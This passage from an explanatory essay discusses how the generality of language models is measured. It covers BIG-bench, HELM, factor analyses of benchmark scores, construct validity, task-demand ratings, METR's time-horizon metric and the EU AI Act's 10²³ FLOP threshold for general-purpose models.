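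Contributors to BIG-bench concentrated on tasks they thought were beyond the models of the time, whereas demo lists came from people sharing what worked. So neither a low BIG-bench average nor a list of successes shows whether models can do most text tasks. But with 204 tasks, researchers could see much more clearly which kinds improved with model size.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) started from a plan instead of a call for ideas. The Stanford researchers set out the kinds of situation in which people might use a language model, which they call scenarios, and the qualities those people might care about. They then chose what to test and listed what they had left out. This partly answers Raji and colleagues' complaint about convenience, since readers can at least see the gaps.

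HELM evaluates models on 16 core scenarios, using seven measures for each: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers could measure 98 of the 112 combinations. They ran 30 models under the same conditions, normally with five examples in the prompt. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, so people who compared models were often comparing scores on different tests.

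HELM ranked models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across scenarios. A win rate uses only the order of the scores on each test, so it avoids adding up points that mean different things. It still depends on which scenarios and other models are included.

### Do scores rise and fall together?

If one general ability lies behind many tasks, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the others. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between scores. In the simplest version there is one such quantity, g:

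score of model j on test i = λᵢ × gⱼ + a part specific to that test

The scores are in standard deviations above or below the average model. The loading λ measures how closely a test follows the general factor g, and λ² is the share of the variation in scores that g explains. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of this kind for human intelligence in 1904.

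Studies of language models have mostly found a strong general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), it accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests, with an average loading of 0.81. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% for another set of results, but also finds support for two more factors.

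The number of factors depends partly on the tests and the method. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models' results on HELM and found three factors, which it interprets as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token). The factors weren't independent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. In the study with 12 tests, a single factor fitted the data poorly, so the researchers added a narrower factor covering knowledge, reading and writing.

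This combination of general and narrower factors is called a bifactor model. It normally assumes that the general factor is unrelated to the narrower ones, which makes it easy to divide the variation among them. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a bifactor model to estimate how much each benchmark adds once general ability is accounted for, but acknowledges that real capabilities probably aren't separate in this way.

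The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. But it also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, the test of short Python programs, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge that wasn't among the five.

### What a common factor leaves open

A common factor is good evidence against the idea that every task is a separate skill. A model that is well above average on nine benchmarks will probably be above average on a tenth. But this only predicts how the model ranks against others. If every model in a study scores close to zero on reversed words, the scores vary too little to correlate with anything, and a factor analysis won't reveal that all the models lack this ability.

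The prediction is also rough. With a loading of 0.81, g accounts for about 66% of the variation in scores on a test. Even if you knew a model's g exactly, your typical error in predicting its score would be 59% of the spread between models (√(1 − 0.81²) = 0.59). For a task nobody has tested, the loading is unknown as well.

A common factor also doesn't have to come from a single ability. The eight versions of GPT-3 differed almost entirely in size, and most of their scores rose with size. A factor analysis of those eight models would almost certainly find a strong general factor, even if translation, arithmetic and trivia had improved for separate reasons. The factors found in these studies do seem to partly reflect size, since the comprehension factor in the HELM data correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

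The title of the 2023 study with 12 tests raises the question of whether its results indicate artificial general intelligence or achievement. A model trained on more text may do better at everything, just as a student who reads more textbooks will do better in both history and chemistry. Overlapping tests could add to the effect. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* points out this overlap and interprets the strong common factor it found partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

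*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that benchmark scores can't show whether general intelligence produced the right answers, because the same items might be solvable as simple classification problems. This is true of any one benchmark but less convincing for a large and varied set, since each benchmark would need its own shortcut. The paper doesn't object to benchmarks where the task itself is the goal, such as reading medical images, and testing whether a model can do such a task doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

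### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides it into several parts, which psychologists worked out for things like personality that nobody can observe directly:

- **Face validity:** the test looks like a reasonable test of the ability.
- **Content validity:** the items cover all the important aspects of the ability.
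- **Convergent validity:** the scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability.
- **Discriminant validity:** the scores don't agree just as well with tests of different abilities.

A demo has high face validity. When GPT-3 explained a passage for a second-grader, it appeared to understand the passage. GLUE is weaker on content validity because its tasks leave out parts of language understanding.

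The strong common factor creates a problem with discriminant validity. If scores on a "reasoning" benchmark correlate as closely with scores on a knowledge benchmark as with scores on other reasoning benchmarks, there is little evidence that it measures reasoning specifically. Developers who advertise separate gains in reasoning, knowledge and common sense may be reporting the same improvement under different names.

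*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) argues, much like Raji and colleagues, that benchmarks can't describe broader capabilities "even when aggregated". *Position* (2025) is more optimistic and treats evaluation as a problem of inference. It argues that researchers should state what they assume a capability is and how it relates to the test items, then estimate the capability and the uncertainty. Others can then at least check the assumptions. The argument from a list of demos leaves them out, so it gives no indication of which new tasks should be easy.

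### Rating tasks by what they demand

One way to make such predictions is to describe each task by the abilities it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates test items on 18 scales and uses the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on new tasks and benchmarks. It also finds that benchmarks often require abilities their makers didn't intend to test.

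For example, suppose items are rated from 0 to 5 on the specialist knowledge they need and from 0 to 5 on the logical reasoning they need. A model might usually succeed on items that need up to level 4 in specialist knowledge, but only up to level 2 in logical reasoning.

| New task | Knowledge needed | Reasoning needed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a legal term | 4 | 1 | Success |
| Work out which of five contract clauses conflict | 3 | 4 | Failure |
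| Solve a short logic puzzle about hats | 0 | 4 | Failure |

The ratings group finding the conflicting clauses with the hat puzzle, but a demo list would put it under the same heading as explaining a legal term. A reader who saw the model explain the term might then expect it to find the clauses too. Judged by the ratings, a hundred tasks that all need little reasoning are also less varied than ten that range from level 0 to level 5.

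The method works only if the scales include whatever makes a task hard for a model. Ratings based only on what people find hard would have wrongly predicted that GPT-3 would do better on reversed words than on anagrams.

### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a single scale that anyone can understand: how long the task takes a person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

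log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. For example, with a horizon of two hours and β = 0.6, the model would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because people could split them up and work in parallel. By the same reasoning, extending OpenAI's gallery from 48 short prompts to 4,800 wouldn't show that a model could do a task that takes a person a day.

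Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the leading models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the update added tasks that would take people far longer, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

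A model doesn't necessarily have an even chance of succeeding at each task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only part of what makes it hard for a model.

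Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treat this as a question of construct validity. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line as METR's curve does. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend.

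The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than the horizons themselves.

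Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The horizon is therefore weak evidence of how many kinds of task a model can do. When METR looked at other areas, including self-driving and using a computer, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

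The gap is clearest for work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models in its November tests to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is good evidence about other checkable tasks, but weaker evidence about tasks that aren't checkable.

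### A wide range of tasks in European law

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and companies that provide such models have special obligations. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks a model must perform, or how to tell whether two tasks are distinct.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who has to comply. They use an "indicative criterion", quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, rather than a list of tasks. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier working paper had proposed a threshold of 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

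A common rule of thumb gives a language model's training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 counts about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For the full GPT-3, this gives about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares the four largest versions with both thresholds.

| Version of GPT-3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the draft's 10²²? | Above the final 10²³? |
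|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters | 3.15 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| 13 billion | 2.34 × 10²² | Yes | No |
| 6.7 billion | 1.21 × 10²² | Yes | No |
| 2.7 billion | 4.86 × 10²¹ | No | No |

The full GPT-3 exceeds the final threshold by a factor of about three, so a model like it would normally count as general-purpose. It is far below 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and adds further duties. The 13-billion-parameter version falls short of the general-purpose threshold by a factor of four, although Brown and colleagues gave it the same range of tasks and it did worse on most of them. The definition leaves unclear whether that is a difference in generality or only in skill.

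Compute is much easier to check than a list of tasks, and it is a sensible first indicator because many abilities improve as training grows. But it doesn't show how the compute was used. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) notes that the threshold roughly matches a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the rule of thumb, that model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, more than 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Training a model to do one narrow job can also take a great deal of compute. The guidelines therefore include examples of models that are in and out of scope, and a company that disputes how its model is classified has to go back to arguing about what the model can do.
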